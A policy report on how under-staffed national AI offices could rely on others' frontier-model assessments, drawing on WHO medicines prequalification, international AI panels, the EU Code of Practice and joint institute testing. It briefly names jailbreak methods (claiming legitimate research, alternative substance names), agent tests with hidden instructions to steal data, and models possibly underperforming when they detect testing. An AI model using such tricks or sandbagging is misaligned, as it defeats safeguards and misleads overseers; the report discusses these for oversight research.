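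Before seeing any report, the authority signs an agreement to use it only for registering and later monitoring that product. It normally names up to three staff members who can download documents from a restricted website. Each signs a personal undertaking that still applies after they leave the job. They can show the reports to colleagues who need them and have accepted equally strict terms. WHO shares only data that it or the manufacturer owns, so sharing a supplier's confidential information about an active ingredient requires the supplier's consent.

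The authority then checks that the product is the same one WHO approved. The technical file, the manufacturing chain and processes, and the specifications must all match. The essential information for users, such as doses, warnings and shelf life, must also match. The brand name and the language of the leaflet can differ.

WHO advises the authority to focus its own review on issues that depend on local use and could endanger health. It gives the example of stability data, which show how long a medicine lasts in storage and matter more in a hot climate. WHO discourages authorities from repeating factory inspections or testing samples before registration, but they keep the right to examine any data and inspect any site. In a presentation on the procedure, WHO (2017) listed options ranging from recognising its result to organising a second review. An authority can also do its own assessment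 and use WHO's as a quality check.

The authority should normally decide within 60 days and has at most 90, not counting time the manufacturer spends answering questions. It can reject a medicine that WHO accepted, or approve it for different uses, but must report its reasons to WHO within 30 days of deciding.

These duties continue after registration. When WHO accepts a change to a product, the manufacturer has 30 days to submit it to any national authority whose rules cover such changes. After WHO shares its assessment of the change, it assumes the authority agrees unless the authority objects within 30 days. If WHO suspends a product, it tells the authorities that registered it and explains why.

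### Faster approvals, but not everywhere

An outside review of prequalification, WHO's *External Assessment Report* (2019), counted 123 registrations under the procedure in 2017, up from 15 in 2013. Of the 2017 registrations, 59 took less than 90 days and 41 took more than 120. Before the procedure began, median registration times in sub-Saharan Africa were one to two years. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* compares a median of 90 days under the procedure with an estimated two years otherwise.

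About half the registrations took longer than 90 days, but most were probably much faster than they would have been before. The size of the gain is uncertain because a before-and-after comparison includes the effects of other reforms, and because manufacturers chose which products to submit. Counting only completed registrations also leaves out applications that authorities refused or never finished. Some of the slower registrations may still have met the official limit, because the assessment counted all the time from application to approval, while the limit excludes the time manufacturers take to respond.

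Results varied between countries. One decided on all 15 of its products within 90 days, while another approved none in less than 120 days. Five countries used the procedure heavily and about eight made limited use of it. In the rest, it had not yet sped up decisions as intended. The assessment identified gaps in national authorities' capacity and skills as major barriers, so an authority can be too short-staffed to make good use of another body's work.

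Comparing two routes within the same country and year removes some of these problems. Two studies allow this for generics, which are copies of existing medicines: *Evaluation of the review models and approval timelines of authorities participating in the East African Medicine Regulatory Harmonisation initiative* and, for West Africa, *Comparison of the review models and regulatory timelines of seven countries participating in the ECOWAS-MRH initiative*.

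| Country and year | Full review of generics, mean days | WHO-prequalified generics, mean days |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 2023 | 284 | 65 |
| Kenya, 2021 | 739 | 341 |
| Rwanda, 2022 | 1,035 | 484 |
| Tanzania, 2023 | 85 | 79 |
| Nigeria, 2023 | 247 | 60 |
| Ghana, 2023 | 56 | 118 |

Uganda and Nigeria approved prequalified generics in about a quarter of the time they needed for a full review. Tanzania saved only six days because its full reviews were already quick, and Ghana took twice as long to approve prequalified generics as it did with a full review. The authorities supplied these figures themselves, and they are means, which a few very slow cases can distort. Rwanda's figure for prequalified products was exactly 90 days, the official limit, in each of the other three years, so some entries may be targets rather than measurements. Prequalified medicines may also arrive with better technical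 files, which would speed up any kind of review.

An expedited procedure can still be slow. *Regulatory Pathways That Facilitated Timely Registration of a New Group A Meningococcal Conjugate Vaccine for Africa's Meningitis Belt Countries* reports that four countries following an expedited review recommended by WHO took 15 to 25 months to register the vaccine. Two others used their ordinary national procedures with WHO support and took three and eight months, although Mali took 16 months with similar support.

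A newer version of the collaborative procedure covers diagnostic tests. WHO reports that 41 authorities take part and that 38 products have been registered, in an average of 71 days. Registration is fast, but the total is less than one product per authority. APACMed (2026), an industry association, complains that reliance programmes sometimes measure success by "vanity metrics" such as the number of agreements, instead of the time and staff they save.

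All these figures measure speed or take-up, not the quality of relying authorities' decisions, which would matter more to an office judging a dangerous AI model. The nearest evidence is that some authorities told the 2019 assessors that WHO's training had helped their staff ask manufacturers more targeted questions.

### Sharing the work in southern Africa

ZaZiBoNa is a work-sharing scheme named after its founders, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia. They started it in 2013 because their medicines authorities had large backlogs, struggled to retain staff and lacked the skills to assess some types of product, according to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative Medicines Registration Initiative*. None of the four was well staffed enough to do all the work for the others, so they pooled the staff and skills they had. AI offices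 have similar staffing problems.

All 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community now take part in ZaZiBoNa, nine of them actively. They had assessed 333 applications by December 2021, with a median of 12 months to a recommendation. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative Medicines Registration Initiative* calls this much shorter than the times some members reported for their national procedures. But the 12 months don't include the time each country then takes to make its own decision. Nobody had evaluated the scheme in a comprehensive, structured way until researchers surveyed the nine active authorities and then manufacturers. Those surveys mainly collected participants' opinions, which can reveal problems but not how long the same applications would have taken without the scheme.

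ZaZiBoNa is not a legal authority and depends on its members for much of its administration. *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices of Countries Participating in the Southern African Development Community* found that members send manufacturers questions about the same product at different times. This delays registration and cancels the benefit of entering several markets together. AI offices that shared the work of testing a model could lose time in the same way if each sent the developer its own questions.

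### Whose work deserves weight?

For years, WHO called a medicines authority "stringent" if, before 23 October 2015, it belonged to an international council that harmonises drug requirements or had certain formal links to that council. Membership was easy to check but was weak evidence of how well an authority was currently working, and a capable authority outside the group could not qualify.

WHO is replacing this label with a list based on measured performance. Its Global Benchmarking Tool covers eight kinds of work: registering products, monitoring side effects, watching the market, licensing companies, inspecting them, laboratory testing, overseeing clinical trials and releasing batches of vaccine. In slides from 2019, WHO said it uses the tool to find gaps and then helps the regulator draw up a plan to fix them. To become a "WHO-listed authority", a regulator must also pass an evaluation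 of its performance in practice.

The list doesn't oblige regulators to rely on any particular authority. WHO advises each regulator to choose its own sources and publish their names and the criteria it used. It also recommends relying on the original assessment where possible, because a decision that relied on someone else's work may have little analysis behind it. WHO's own collaborative procedure likewise excludes medicines that it prequalified based on a stringent authority's approval, because WHO has no detailed reports of its own to share.

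A good source assessor can also get worse. According to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), 35 experienced staff left the department in a year of deep cuts to development aid. Its director called their departure a considerable loss of knowledge and capacity.

### What makes reliance sound?

A source assessor assesses one product by one method. The relying authority then draws a conclusion about the product on its own market, under its own law. That conclusion may be wrong if the two products differ, if the method measured something other than what the law is meant to control, or if the assessor did the work badly, which a one-line verdict won't reveal.

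A regulator can therefore soundly rely on another body's assessment only if the assessed product is identical to the one it is regulating, both sides accept the methods, the regulator has the full report, and the assessor is known to be competent. The regulator also needs someone who can read the report well enough to notice a problem. None of these conditions fully holds for frontier models yet, but some would be easier to meet than others.

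**An identical product.** It may be easier to confirm that two countries are getting the same AI model than the same medicine, because a developer can serve one model to every country from the same data centres, while a medicine may come from different factories and face different climates. The harder problem is that a model changes over time. A test result applies to a particular set of trained parameters, with particular safeguards, instructions and software tools, and the developer can change any of these after release. A model that failed at hacking in a test without internet access might succeed once the developer adds it.

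A milder version of this problem occurs with vaccines. The 2019 assessment found that some vaccine makers avoided WHO's procedure because their products changed often after approval and the procedure handled changes poorly. If a developer made an important change to its model every two months, an office that relied on another body's assessment and took 90 days to decide would always be deciding on an outdated version.

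Requiring that nothing change would not work either. WHO's procedure for diagnostic tests requires, among other things, the same product name, version, codes, manufacturing site and component suppliers. *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics in low- and middle-income countries*, which gives manufacturers' views, warns that such strict criteria may be hard for some products to meet. For AI models, offices could instead agree which changes matter. The developer would report those changes, and the source assessor would repeat only the tests they might affect.

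Medicines regulators have agreed on common file formats and kinds of study, such as tests of whether a generic drug behaves in the body like the original. AI offices have few equivalents. Two competent institutes can report different success rates for the same model because one allowed it more attempts or built better tools for it. National institutes have begun testing models together, partly to reduce such differences.

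WHO says an authority can rely on an assessment made to different standards, as long as those standards are at least as high as its own. An AI office can sometimes judge whether they are. For example, a test that gives a model twenty attempts with its safeguards off is stricter than one that gives it a single attempt with them on. Weak testing usually lowers a model's score, so an office can also rely more readily on a finding that a model is above a danger threshold than on a finding that it is below.

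WHO calls lack of access to complete assessments a major barrier to reliance. *The role of assessment reports in enabling regulatory reliance* (2025), from the drug industry association IFPMA, likewise describes sharing the report as a key enabler. One national authority told the 2019 assessors that WHO's procedure had become more useful once the authority could read the full assessments instead of public summaries.

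A report on a frontier model may contain trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, such as a method for defeating the model's safeguards. Without those details, the office relying on the report might be unable to judge the test. Regulators could adapt WHO's arrangement, which uses written consent, named readers and a restricted website, and add stronger security.

Getting developers to consent would probably be harder. A drug manufacturer lets WHO share its reports to get faster access to a market, but a developer that can release its model without prior approval gains much less. The EU AI Office can instead demand information from the developer, including any copy the developer holds of an outside evaluation. But that power covers companies, so it would not oblige a foreign institute to hand over its own notes and test transcripts.

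A regulator that uses an institute's assessment needs to know whether the institute is competent, but nobody grades AI institutes as WHO grades medicines authorities. The regulator can look at indirect evidence, such as the size of an institute's technical team or the number of vulnerabilities that developers credit it with finding. The UK's AISI does better than the US office, CAISI, on both measures, but neither shows what an institute missed. A more direct check would be to plant a hidden flaw in a model, give the model to several institutes and see which find the flaw.

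Each speciality would need its own grade, since an institute that is good at testing for cyber attacks may be weak on biological weapons. Grades would also need frequent renewal, because a small team can lose most of its knowledge of one subject when a few people leave.

WHO says that a regulator that relies on another body's assessment usually needs senior staff who can apply foreign information to local circumstances. For a medicine, those circumstances include the climate and the other drugs that patients take. For a frontier model, they might include the languages people use to get around its safeguards, the software that runs the country's hospitals and power stations, and the thresholds in national law.

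Reading an assessment should still take far less work than producing one. Suppose a full assessment of a model takes ten months of specialist time and a careful reading takes two. Five offices working separately would spend 50 months. If one did the assessment and the other four relied on it, all five together would spend 18. Every office would still need people who understood the tests, but four would need them for two months instead of ten.

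## What can international expert panels and shared rulebooks supply?

International bodies working on AI mostly supply material that is more general than the single-product assessments WHO shares with medicines authorities. Expert panels summarise what scientists know about the risks. Shared rulebooks are codes, standards and reporting formats that several governments use instead of each writing its own, and they set out what developers should document. Both can save a small office a lot of reading and drafting, but they rarely include a test of the model the office is worried about.

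Three groups of experts matter most for frontier models.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair picks the writers; governments and international organisations nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The European Commission, after an open call |
| How they settle a finding | The chair seeks consensus, then decides | They document both consensus and disagreement | A majority of members must support an alert about a model |
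| How often they report | Yearly, with some updates in between | Yearly | No fixed schedule |
| Access to unpublished material | None; they summarise existing research | None; they summarise existing research | Possible, if the AI Office agrees |
| Output so far | Reports in January 2025 and February 2026, two updates in late 2025 | Preliminary report in July 2026 | A special meeting in October 2026; no publicly known alert |

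### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit wanted a shared report on the evidence about advanced AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to produce it. The UK agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find the report a long-term international home (UK government, 2025). Much of the secretariat works at AISI, so the best-staffed national institute already helps to produce a report that every other government can read for free.

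More than 30 people wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based.

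The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out a procedure for resolving disagreements among the advisers. The chair and secretariat first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the chair decides what the report will say, and advisers who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or appendix. This procedure dates from the first report, but the chair still had ultimate responsibility for the 2026 edition. A ministry can therefore cite the report as the judgement of a large group of scientists, but it can't assume that its own government has agreed to every sentence.

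The report makes no policy recommendations. A ministry can learn from it how strong the evidence for a risk is, but not how much risk to accept or what to require of a developer.

The writers had full discretion over the content of the 2026 draft, and the companies that reviewed it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, could only comment. Their involvement might still worry a regulator of those companies, but a bigger problem is that much of the evidence comes from the developers. For example, the one recent study Bengio and colleagues cite as finding that AI substantially helps with biological weapons was Anthropic's. The writers could judge how convincing that study was, but they couldn't repeat it.

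An annual report also dates quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, the report's chair and two lead writers, acknowledged this in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which explained why they were publishing an update only nine months after the first edition. A second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November (Bengio 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). Updates shorten the delay, but the writers still have to wait for somebody to test a model and publish the results. The biological section of the 2026 edition discusses Claude Opus 4, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, all from 2025, and has nothing on models released late in 2026.

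Explanations of what makes evidence strong or weak should stay useful longer than the scores. An official who learns why a quiz about viruses is weaker evidence than a laboratory trial can apply that reasoning to next year's models.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its own panel by resolution in August 2025 and appointed 40 members in February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, 2026). UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records an objection that the panel's mandate went too far. According to Minkara, the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and will serve until February 2029.

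Bengio also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. The panel presented the report to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance, and plans a fuller one for 2027.

The panel concluded that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. It also called the institutions needed for independent assessments "embryonic" (The Indian Express, *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*). Phillips (2026) writes in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* that without independent testing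 like that in the drug and aircraft industries, assurance that a model is safe depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

These findings describe the shortage of experts but do little to relieve it. The panel covers security, healthcare, education, jobs, human rights, culture and the environment, so its report has less room for the details of testing than the International AI Safety Report, which narrowed its scope in 2026 to risks at the frontier of AI. The UN report may be more useful politically. An official trying to persuade a finance ministry to pay for AI specialists can cite a body that the General Assembly appointed, and a government outside any network of AI institutes can still take part in the Dialogue.

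### The EU panel and its power to raise an alert

The EU's panel, by contrast, was set up to help enforce the AI Act. The Commission opened applications in June 2025 and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country can have more than three. Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

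The panel advises the AI Office on how to test models and which ones to classify as posing systemic risk, the category with the strictest duties. The Commission can also appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf. This lets experts who wouldn't move to Brussels for a one-year contract do some of the office's technical work, including some from countries whose citizens can't apply for its contract posts.

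The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. According to the text of the Act on ai-act-law.eu, the panel can do this if it suspects that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

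The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time. A majority of the whole panel, 31 of the 60 members, must approve it, and it must give the facts and the reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, require the developer to act, or close the alert. If the office asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when the panel has supplied it. The office must consider the alert but does not have to act on it.

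Before the panel raises an alert, the member leading a task can ask for the developer's documents if at least a third of the panel, 20 members, agrees. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it can refuse access if it expects a security or confidentiality problem. If it approves the request, only the lead member and two contributors can read the documents.

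This restriction protects trade secrets, but if an alert depended on confidential documents, at least 28 of the 31 members needed to approve it would not have read them. They would have to rely on three colleagues. A medicines regulator relies on another authority in a similar way, but it receives the full report, which makes that reliance sound.

The panel also depends on the AI Office, the body it is supposed to alert. The office helps run the panel's secretariat and controls the panel's access to documents. Members receive a fee for tasks the office requests, but the rules provide none for alerts that members start themselves. However, the office must report regularly on the panel's document requests, and on its own decisions about them, to the AI Board, where the 27 member states sit, so it would have to explain repeated refusals to their governments.

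No alert from the panel is publicly known. The European Commission's web page *AI Scientific Panel*, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions none, but the panel could have sent one privately, since the Commission may keep confidential information out of what it publishes. The page does mention a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which people lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

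Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 to watch developers during the year before its full powers took effect. But it didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for ten of those twelve months. Recruiting the panel took almost a year, even though the work was part-time and members could keep their jobs and stay at home.

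### Three panels, many of the same people

The three panels share members, so a ministry shouldn't count their agreement about a risk as three separate confirmations. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one. At least ten of the EU panel's 60 members, including its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 safety report.

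Some overlap is unavoidable in such a small field, and it helps the panels avoid repeating each other's work. But if their shared members all misjudge something, the panels are likely to make the same mistake. The panels also compete for these members' time. The Commission normally assigns three members to a task, so the EU panel could handle at most 20 tasks at once if nobody worked on two. Most of its members also have full-time jobs elsewhere.

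### The EU's Code of Practice

Panels can tell an office what evidence to look for. A rulebook can make the developer supply it in a standard form.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. A developer that signs it writes a framework explaining how it will assess risks and when it will consider them acceptable. For each model, it then sends the AI Office a report on the risks it identified, the tests it ran, the safeguards it added and its reasons for releasing the model. The report must cover the same four kinds of risk as the AI Office's safety unit.

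If each developer chose its own format, an examiner might spend weeks identifying and requesting missing test details. The Code requires developers to explain how they tried to draw out a model's full abilities and to include samples of its output from the tests. A lawyer can check that both are included, which leaves specialists free to judge their quality.

The Code also makes developers easier to compare. If five of them describe how they tested for biological risk and a sixth writes only one sentence about it, even an official with little scientific training can see which one to question first.

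The Code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign. The AI Office now expects companies either to have signed or to be complying in some other way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A company that complies another way may be just as careful, but the office then has to work out how its documents match the law, which the Code was meant to spare it.

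A developer can fill in every section of a standard format and still have run a weak test, or have left out the result that worried its staff. The format does make a misleading answer riskier, because the developer has made a specific claim that an incident or an outside test could later contradict, though someone would still have to notice. In the EU, the Commission can also fine a company for misleading it.

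### The OECD reporting framework

The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, through the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, launched a reporting framework to go with it. The OECD publishes companies' answers to a common set of questions about how they identify risks, protect their models, deal with incidents and organise responsibility for safety.

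A government with no power over developers can use the framework for free. Before meeting a company, an official can read what the company has said about its testing and ask whether it did the same for its latest model. Without such a framework, each government might send its own questionnaire, which would take staff time to write and might get no reply.

The answers are less useful for judging a particular model, because they describe a company's general practices. Companies also write the answers themselves, and the OECD, unlike the Commission, can't fine them for misleading ones. Inaccurate answers could still damage a company's reputation if someone discovered them.

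### Technical standards

A technical standard can go further than a questionnaire and specify how to do something. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and an auditor can certify that a company follows it. A regulator that trusts the auditor doesn't have to inspect the company's procedures itself. But the certificate covers only management, so a certified company could still release a model that helps people build weapons.

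European standards can have more legal force. The EU's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the AI Act, mainly for AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment and education. If the Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. National authorities can then check companies against one technical text instead of 27 interpretations of the same legal phrase, which should help countries that have barely begun to staff their authorities. For general-purpose models, companies can rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard exists.

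Companies send many of the people who write standards. The work takes years of meetings, and a large developer can spare an engineer more easily than a government office with ten specialists can. Those engineers know what is technically possible, but their employers gain if the requirements are cheap to meet. The European Commission checks European standards before giving them legal force, though it needs experts to do that well. Governments could also get more from fewer delegates, for example if several small countries shared one who was well prepared.

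Standards take even longer than panel reports. The bodies writing the European ones missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. A standard for frontier model tests would be harder still to write, because specialists haven't settled on the methods. According to the UK AISI, members of the international network of AI institutes who met in San Diego thought a common template for outside evaluators' reports could be useful but couldn't agree on how flexible it should be. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, including the tools around a model, but not on how. A detailed standard written now could force developers to keep using tests after researchers have abandoned them.

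For the next few years, rules about what to report will probably be more useful than rules about how to test. A developer can describe its method and results whatever method it uses, and the description will still make sense after the method changes.

### One ministry, one model, three technical staff

Suppose a ministry in an EU member state has a software engineer, a statistician and a security specialist. A developer releases a new model, and the minister wants to know within a month whether it makes a biological attack more likely, but none of the three is a biologist. The developer's public safety report says the model is good at solving laboratory problems and that safeguards block dangerous requests.

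Officials who lack AI safety expertise could start with the biological section of the International AI Safety Report. It shows that strong results on laboratory questions are no longer unusual. One earlier model, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. The report also explains that such a score shouldn't be treated as a measure of danger, because an attacker would still need equipment, controlled materials and the skill to carry out complicated steps. Some experts think those barriers remain high for novices.

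An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Researchers usually choose a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one, because a realistic experiment could break laws or treaties against biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues found that earlier uplift studies showed little or no effect, but that many were small and soon out of date. A more recent study found that models without safeguards helped people substantially.

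The statistician could use this immediately. Suppose the developer's safety report describes a trial in which 50 novices used the model and 50 had only the internet. Ten people in the first group and five in the second completed the task, and the developer concludes that the difference was not statistically significant. The success rates, 20% and 10%, differ by ten percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24 points. The model might have given no help, or it might have more than tripled the success rate. The ministry can point out, without employing a biologist, that the trial was too small to be reassuring.

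The section would also give the security specialist questions to ask the developer. One is whether the developer tested for two methods researchers have used to get past safeguards: claiming to do legitimate research and using alternative terms for dangerous substances. Another is whether the model can operate specialised biological design software. One survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Most evaluations test one tool at a time, so a developer could miss what its model can do in combination with another program.

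The UN panel's report would add little about this model, but the ministry could use the report to explain to the minister why three people can't run the test themselves, and why most other governments couldn't either.

The EU panel could offer more, but perhaps not in time. National market surveillance authorities, which check AI products under the Act, can ask it for help through the AI Office. If the ministry isn't such an authority, it would have to persuade one to ask, and the request would have to concern that authority's own enforcement work, such as checking a product built on the model. The AI Office has two weeks to decide. If it agrees, the Commission appoints three experts. If the experts want the developer's confidential documents, they need the support of 20 panel members and another decision from the office. That decision can take two more weeks, so the minister's month could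 end before the developer receives the request.

If the developer has signed the Code of Practice, it has probably already written down much of what the ministry wants to know, but it sends the full report on the model to the AI Office. The ministry can read any summary the developer publishes and ask the office what else it can share. If the office refuses, the ministry will at least know that people with more expertise have the report and are responsible for reading it.

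The company's answers under the OECD framework would show whether it claims to test all its models for biological risk. If it does, but the public safety report describes no such test for this model, the ministry would have good reason to ask the company about the omission. A management certificate would show only that the company has procedures for handling risk.

The three staff could now advise the minister that the model may give novices some help, that the published trial can't establish how much, and that the danger depends heavily on safeguards nobody outside the company has reported testing. They could attach a list of questions for the developer and say which results would change their view.

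They still couldn't say how much this model helps a novice when its safeguards are off, how long those safeguards would hold against a determined user, or whether the model performed worse because it detected that it was being tested. They would need someone who had tested the model to answer those questions. They also wouldn't know how easily someone in their own country could obtain the materials and laboratory space, though the health and interior ministries might.

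## What can joint testing and agreements between national institutes supply?

A ministry with three technical staff can't test for itself how a new model behaves with its safeguards off. National institutes can run such tests, and ten of them have belonged to an international network since November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union, which takes part through its AI Office.

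In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflects a narrower interest in measuring what AI can do. Members still have their own aims. NIST (2026), the parent body of the US office, CAISI, wrote that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science.

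In 2026 the network met in Seoul and finished its first guide to good practice, but it doesn't seem to have run any new joint tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) searched for every exercise the network had published by October 2026 and found three, the latest from July 2025.

### Three joint tests

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
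|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; UK for a cybersecurity strand | Singapore; UK for a cybersecurity strand |
| Other members with a recorded role | None named | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, US | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models, one of them open-weight |
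| Material | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Prompts in ten languages, over 6,000 of them newly translated | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| Main result | Much better scores in English than in Yoruba or Swahili | Acceptable answers: 85.1% and 73.7% on average | Tasks passed: about 46% and 23% on average |

For the two later exercises, the models, material and results in the table leave out the cybersecurity strands.

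The language exercise tested whether a model's safeguards still work when the user doesn't write in English. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore put them to both models, a third model judged the answers, and people at the participating institutes then judged them again in languages they knew. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The gap between the two models could be larger, reaching 31 percentage points in Kiswahili.

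The automated judge was not reliable enough for the institutes to use unsupervised. It disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Often the tested model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

Local knowledge also changed which tests were valid. One copyright prompt concerned T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested whether a model would help someone break the law.

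The agent exercise used models that carry out tasks, such as reading files or sending messages, with software tools. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group included tasks that were harmless but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

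*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. These low rates reflect both unsafe behaviour and incompetence, because an agent could fail by helping a fraudster, refusing a harmless request, or being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

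The samples were also small. A pass rate near 50% on 156 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The two automated judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks. In at least seven English tests, the agent seemed to realise it was in a simulation.

### Did different testers get different results?

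A regulator thinking of relying on a foreign institute would want to know how much two institutes would disagree about the same model. The joint testing exercises only partly show this, because most of the headline figures come from single runs by Singapore.

Some members did run their own versions. Japan and Australia repeated part of the language exercise with slightly different computing set-ups. In the agent exercise, South Korea tested 11 values of the setting that controls how random a model's output is, with five runs at each, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models generally behaved more safely than smaller ones, except for one large model in the fraud tests. France tried another model and rewrote the automated judge's instructions, which had required it to identify the type of task even though the testers already knew it.

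These variations help to show which details of a test matter, but not what would happen if ten institutes each received the same model and question and chose their own methods. That experiment would be more useful to a regulator that relies on other institutes' tests, but more expensive.

Human annotators also disagreed over whether an agent does harm if it sends someone's medical details to a doctor without removing the name. Participants concluded that testers should decide how to judge such cases before testing. They also recommended repeating each test several times, making simulated tools more realistic, adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, and examining the steps an agent takes as well as the outcome.

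Nobody could have used the results to regulate a model. Vij and colleagues named the two models in the language exercise but didn't reveal which one got which score, and Seah and colleagues didn't name either of the two they tested. Both groups stated that their purpose was to improve the methods.

### Who did the work?

Adan and colleagues used the three reports to record what each institute had done. The leaders ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and the UK did both in all three exercises. Australia ran tests in the last two, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests in the agent exercise. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

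An institute can contribute a lot to joint testing and still depend on others, as Kenya's did. Its staff wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added risks that matter in their region. Singapore then ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan staff, who were best placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, had little control over the scoring.

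Adan and colleagues argue that institutes in this position take part without gaining the authority to decide what to test. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the reports whether Kenya and Canada wanted a bigger role. Canada is rich and has its own institute, so a lack of money probably doesn't fully explain its smaller role. It may simply have agreed to concentrate on Farsi and Cantonese.

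The EU AI Office's progress is more encouraging. It only commented on other people's work in the language exercise, but in the agent exercise its staff ran cybersecurity tests and read the records of what the agents did. The office needs similar skills when a developer sends it a reassuring test result. But Adan and colleagues estimate that only four of the report's authors came from the office, which means few of its staff got this practice.

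### Shared software and guidance

An institute can also give others tools to run their own tests. Evaluation software sends tasks to a model, records what the model does and scores the result. AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are two free programs of this kind. Both come with many public benchmarks installed, so a new office doesn't have to write that code itself. Singapore also put the prompts from the language exercise on Moonshot, so anyone can repeat the test on a newer model.

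The software doesn't include everything an experienced tester has. If a benchmark's questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, which makes the scores unreliable. Publishing detailed tests for biological weapons could also help an attacker. Canada's institute has argued for publishing as much as possible about evaluations while withholding sensitive datasets and methods for breaking safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A small office can download the software for free, but it will need a trusted partner or its own specialists for the tests that matter most to national security.

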